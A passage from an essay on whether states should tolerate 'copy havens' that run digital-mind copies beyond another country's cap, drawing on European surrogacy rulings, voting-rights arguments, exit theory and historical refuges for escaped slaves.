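| *Paradiso and Campanelli v. Italy* (2017) | Took a baby from a couple with no biological tie to the child | No violation |
| *S.-H. v. Poland* (2021) | Refused citizenship to twins who lived in Israel with their parents | Complaint rejected |
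| *D.B. and Others v. Switzerland* (2022) | Gave a boy no way to gain his second father for over seven years | Violated the child's rights |
| *K.K. and Others v. Denmark* (2022) | Refused an adoption because the couple had paid the surrogate | Violated the twins' rights but not the mother's |
| *C v. Italy* (2023) | Left a four-year-old with no legal parents | Violated the child's rights |

The court also advised in 2019 that a state need not copy a foreign birth certificate into its register, as long as it offers another route to legal parenthood, such as prompt adoption. A state may therefore check the facts first and choose its own procedure, but it generally can't leave a child's legal status unresolved to make an example of the parents.

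The Danish case came closest to the dilemma over copies, and the judges split four to three. According to the registry's summary of *K.K. and Others v. Denmark* (2022), Danish law banned any adoption for which someone had paid, to protect surrogates from exploitation and children from being treated as goods. The majority thought these aims justified the ban's effect on the mother but not its effect on the twins. Denmark changed its law from January 2025, and EAPIL's *Council of Europe Finds Danish Measures on Surrogacy Ensure Compliance* (2025) reports that European governments accepted the change that June.

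### What happened to the French ban

French surrogacy law has changed in stages, and a newsletter for judges, RJECC's *Infolettre du Réseau Judiciaire Européen en matière Civile et Commerciale* (2024), covers most of them. The courts allowed some registrations in 2015, adoption by the father's spouse in 2017 and full registration in 2019. But in 2021 Parliament limited registration to the biological parent, so the other parent had to adopt.

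Some couples instead asked French judges to recognise the foreign court's judgment. According to the Cour de cassation's press release *GPA* (2024), the papers must show who took part and that they all consented, including the surrogate's consent to the effect on her parental rights. A month later the court ruled that the parent didn't need a biological tie to the child. In July 2026 it ruled for a male couple whose children were born in Canada, according to Pakistan Today's *France court backs recognition of surrogacy births* (2026). The Mennessons had by then registered their twins through a special review procedure, according to the Council of Europe's *Mennesson v. France*.

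France still prohibits surrogacy, but a French couple who hire a surrogate in Toronto can expect to become the child's legal parents. The remaining deterrents are mostly the cost and the paperwork, though it is unclear whether more couples have gone abroad as a result. A state that wanted to deter them further would have to punish the parents, as Italy decided to do in 2024.

Recognition in one country also doesn't guarantee recognition in another. Ziegler (2026), in *Surrogacy divides EU*, reports that a proposed EU regulation on parenthood has stalled after nearly four years because ministers could not agree unanimously. Tryfonidou (2026), in *Cross-Border Recognition of Parenthood by Same-Sex Couples under the ECHR*, discusses a boy with two Polish mothers whose British birth certificate Poland refused to register. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the boy but found no harm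 to the family's life together, partly because they lived in Britain and had no concrete plans to move. Tryfonidou objects that Poland's refusal may itself affect where such families can live. The same could happen with copies, since few would apply to move to a state that didn't recognise them, and its government could then claim that the policy hurt nobody.

### How copies differ from children

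These rulings are a moral guide to Lucia's case more than a legal one, since no European court has decided whether a digital mind has human rights. The judges also considered one family at a time. In the Danish case, the majority weighed the interests of two particular children against those of the unnamed people whom paid surrogacy might harm, and a particular child's interests will often prevail. If a state had capped its digital population at 100,000 and a million copies applied to enter, each might have a good case on its own, but admitting them all would end the cap.

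The state could instead admit copies by quota, as many countries do with migrants, and count them towards the cap. Lucia might wait for years, but Italy would not be penalizing her for where she was made.

Copies are an easier case than surrogacy in another respect. People who use a surrogate want the law to tie the child to them, so recognising the child also gives the parents what they wanted. Draghici (2024), in *A Right to the Recognition of Intentional Parenthood?*, calls such a parent an "incidental beneficiary". Marlow, the invented translation firm, wants copies it can own. If its home state treated every copy that reached its territory as a free person, Marlow would lose a worker each time. Accepting a copy as a free person would reward its maker only if she wanted it to be free, perhaps to gain a voter or to have more of herself in the world.

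Lucia may also have done something wrong. She remembers deciding to evade the cap and paying the company, because she and her original were one person until the copying. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share some responsibilities, much as a person must answer for what she did ten years ago. On that view Italy could fine Lucia as well as her original, though fining all ten in full would punish one decision ten times. A copy restored from an older backup would not remember the decision. A copy made from a stolen file would be a victim, and Bostrom and Shulman compare such theft to kidnapping.

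### Limiting the votes of copies

A penalty that hurt the maker but not the copy would avoid much of the dilemma. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest something close to this, in which copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds. A party would waste its money making a million copies of a loyal supporter if none of them could vote.

The suggestion seems to conflict with the same paper's principle that two minds with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. Under the suggestion, two nearly identical uploads could live in Milan, one made within the cap and one outside it, and only the first could vote. Bostrom and Shulman answer that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, a doctor might give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because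 she has more years to gain, without thinking that the older one matters less.

That is consistent, but the medical example doesn't justify the voting rule. The younger patient has more at stake, whereas both uploads have the same interest in voting and differ only in how someone else made them. The US Supreme Court was suspicious of this kind of reasoning in *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), after Texas let schools turn away children who had entered the country illegally. The Court thought making children answer for their parents' conduct was unjust. But its ruling gave the children schooling but not citizenship, and a state might likewise protect copies fully while withholding the vote.

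A shared vote would probably achieve the same thing more fairly. Under the rule that Shulman and Bostrom suggested earlier, the party's supporter and her million copies would share one vote, whether or not the copying was legal. The proposal about illegal replication also wouldn't cover copies that a citizen of the haven made of herself at home, since she broke no law. A capping state could treat those copies like other foreigners, who usually can't vote in national elections until they become citizens.

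Withholding votes from copies can't replace a cap on their number, because it works only while they are few. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small share of the people it governs, and that a state could soon reach that point if it let a developer mass-produce digital minds. Italy, with about 59 million people, might defend a rule that denied votes to 100,000 copies. If it had 500 million copies, about nine in ten residents would live under laws they had no part in making.

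### Havens as insurance against bad caps

The examples so far have assumed that Italy's cap is a reasonable law that outsiders want to evade. But a cap could be a mistake, for instance if nearly all copies enjoy their lives and wages don't fall. It could also be a tool of oppression, for instance if a dictator allowed each minister a thousand copies and didn't allow critics any.

Havens look like useful insurance against such laws, but they weaken good caps as well. Suppose a cap has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm. On average it is worth 40 units. A haven that undoes a fifth of its effects, good and bad, lowers that to 32. More generally, let *p* be the chance that the cap is a mistake, *B* the good it does if it isn't, *H* the harm it does if it is, and *L* the share of its effects that the haven undoes. The haven then changes the average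 outcome by

−*L* × [(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*].

The part in square brackets is the value of the cap, so on these assumptions a haven helps only if the cap isn't worth having.

The insurance argument is stronger if letting a few minds escape the rules does a lot of good. If a worldwide ban outlawed one kind of mind, a haven that ran fifty of them would keep that kind in existence while barely changing the number of digital minds in the world. This is a reason to tolerate small havens, but it gives little reason to tolerate one with 100 million copies.

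### Whether exit improves governments

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a different reason to value havens in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They imagined a government that voters can't fully control and that tries to raise as much revenue as it can. Such a government has to tax people and capital less if they can move elsewhere. Brennan and Buchanan therefore distrusted agreements among governments to align taxes, which they saw as similar to price-fixing. An agreement to close every copy haven would deserve the same suspicion.

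Their argument applies better to taxes than to caps. A government that wanted only revenue would have little reason to limit copies it could tax. It might use a cap to create a shortage and sell permits to its friends, and a haven would make those permits less valuable. But if voters want the cap to protect wages or prevent suffering, pressure from havens works against those voters.

Exit can also make reform less likely, as Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). For example, when Nigeria's railways had to compete with lorries, the customers who cared most about good service switched to the roads. The railways could rely on public money, so the lost fares didn't force them to improve, and they no longer heard from the people most likely to complain. A bad cap might survive in the same way if the uploads and firms that most disliked it left for a haven.

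Hanson disagrees with Bostrom and Shulman about whether low-paid copies would have lives worth living, though, and a haven with a million of them might help to settle the question. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis defended letting states set different policies on the grounds that one state can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. A haven that sells translations worldwide doesn't meet that condition. Its results might also mislead, because owners would tend to send their most compliant minds. And if the experiment went badly, the copies would already have suffered by the time anyone found out.

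### Minds that need refuge

The case for havens is strongest for copies that already exist. If a cap requires Marlow to go from 1,000 copies to 100, the other 900 minds have to stop running. Marlow could store them, but they would run again only if a later government allowed it. A haven could let them continue their lives.

People fleeing slavery relied on foreign law in much the same way. In 1693 the king of Spain offered freedom to those who escaped from the English colonies to Florida and became Catholics. Thornton and Lucie Blackburn escaped from Kentucky and reached Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, in 1833. American officials asked for them back, and Upper Canada refused. Slaveholders saw such places as a threat to their property and their laws. If a cap oppressed digital minds, other jurisdictions could be right to defy it in the same way.

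But the Blackburns chose to go to Canada, whereas an owner would often choose where a copy ran. In the same way, American settlers in the 1820s and 1830s took enslaved people to Texas, then part of Mexico, and kept them in bondage there by making them sign contracts for up to 99 years of labour, which got round Mexican restrictions.

Even a copy without an owner could leave a haven only if someone sent her file abroad and someone there ran it. Unless the instance in the haven then stopped running, an almost identical mind would stay behind. Whoever controlled the haven's machines could also block the transfer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison or kill digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing.

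Havens would also compete for owners, because owners would choose where to do business. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* predicts that competition will erode any protection that costs money. Governments would then favor owners, for fear that they would leave, even when this harmed the copies. States with caps would make this worse if they turned away every copy that managed to leave a haven.

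### The right of other countries to have a cap

One objection to leaving copy havens open is that they could undermine self-government in the capping states. Grimmelmann explains that self-government, a political community's ability to choose the rules it lives under, is one meaning of the rule of law. If HavenCo, the data haven on Sealand, had fully succeeded, no country could have chosen strict laws on copyright, privacy or gambling. Similarly, if copy havens undid every cap, it would be pointless to vote for one.

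A haven's citizens have a right to govern themselves too, and they may decide to live among a million copies. That gives them a good claim to run copies for their own purposes, but a weaker claim to run a business whose customers come only to escape laws at home, as HavenCo's did. The objection to havens also assumes that the public chose the cap. It has little force if a dictatorship set the cap, and less than usual if the state has many digital minds who had no vote on it.

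### Which havens to tolerate

Capping states don't have to treat all havens alike. The facts below would make one easier or harder to leave alone.

| | Easier to tolerate | Harder to tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to come | The copies apply for themselves | Owners send files |
| Leaving | Any copy can move out, and nobody keeps a duplicate running | The owner or the host must agree |
| Inspection | Outsiders can speak to any copy in private | Nobody outside can check |
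| Growth | It shelters existing minds and limits new ones | It makes copies on demand |
| Customers | Mostly local | Mostly in the capping states |
| The cap it weakens | A total ban, or one that the public never chose | A moderate cap with wide support |

Which facts matter most depends on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to prevent bad lives, inspection and the freedom to leave matter most, and the location of the customers hardly matters. If it is meant to protect wages, the customers' location matters far more than either. States that fear a shift in power should look mainly at growth, however well the haven treats its copies.

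A haven with 50,000 uploads who all applied for themselves, can leave when they like and work mostly for local customers would do little harm to any of these aims. It might save minds that would otherwise be switched off under a bad law. A haven with 5 million owned copies and no inspectors has a much weaker claim to be left alone, even if the cap it undermines is too strict. Capping states could promise not to sanction havens that meet published conditions, much as the Montreal Protocol spared non-members that obeyed its limits. Havens would then have a reason to let inspectors in, and copies who wanted to leave could tell them.
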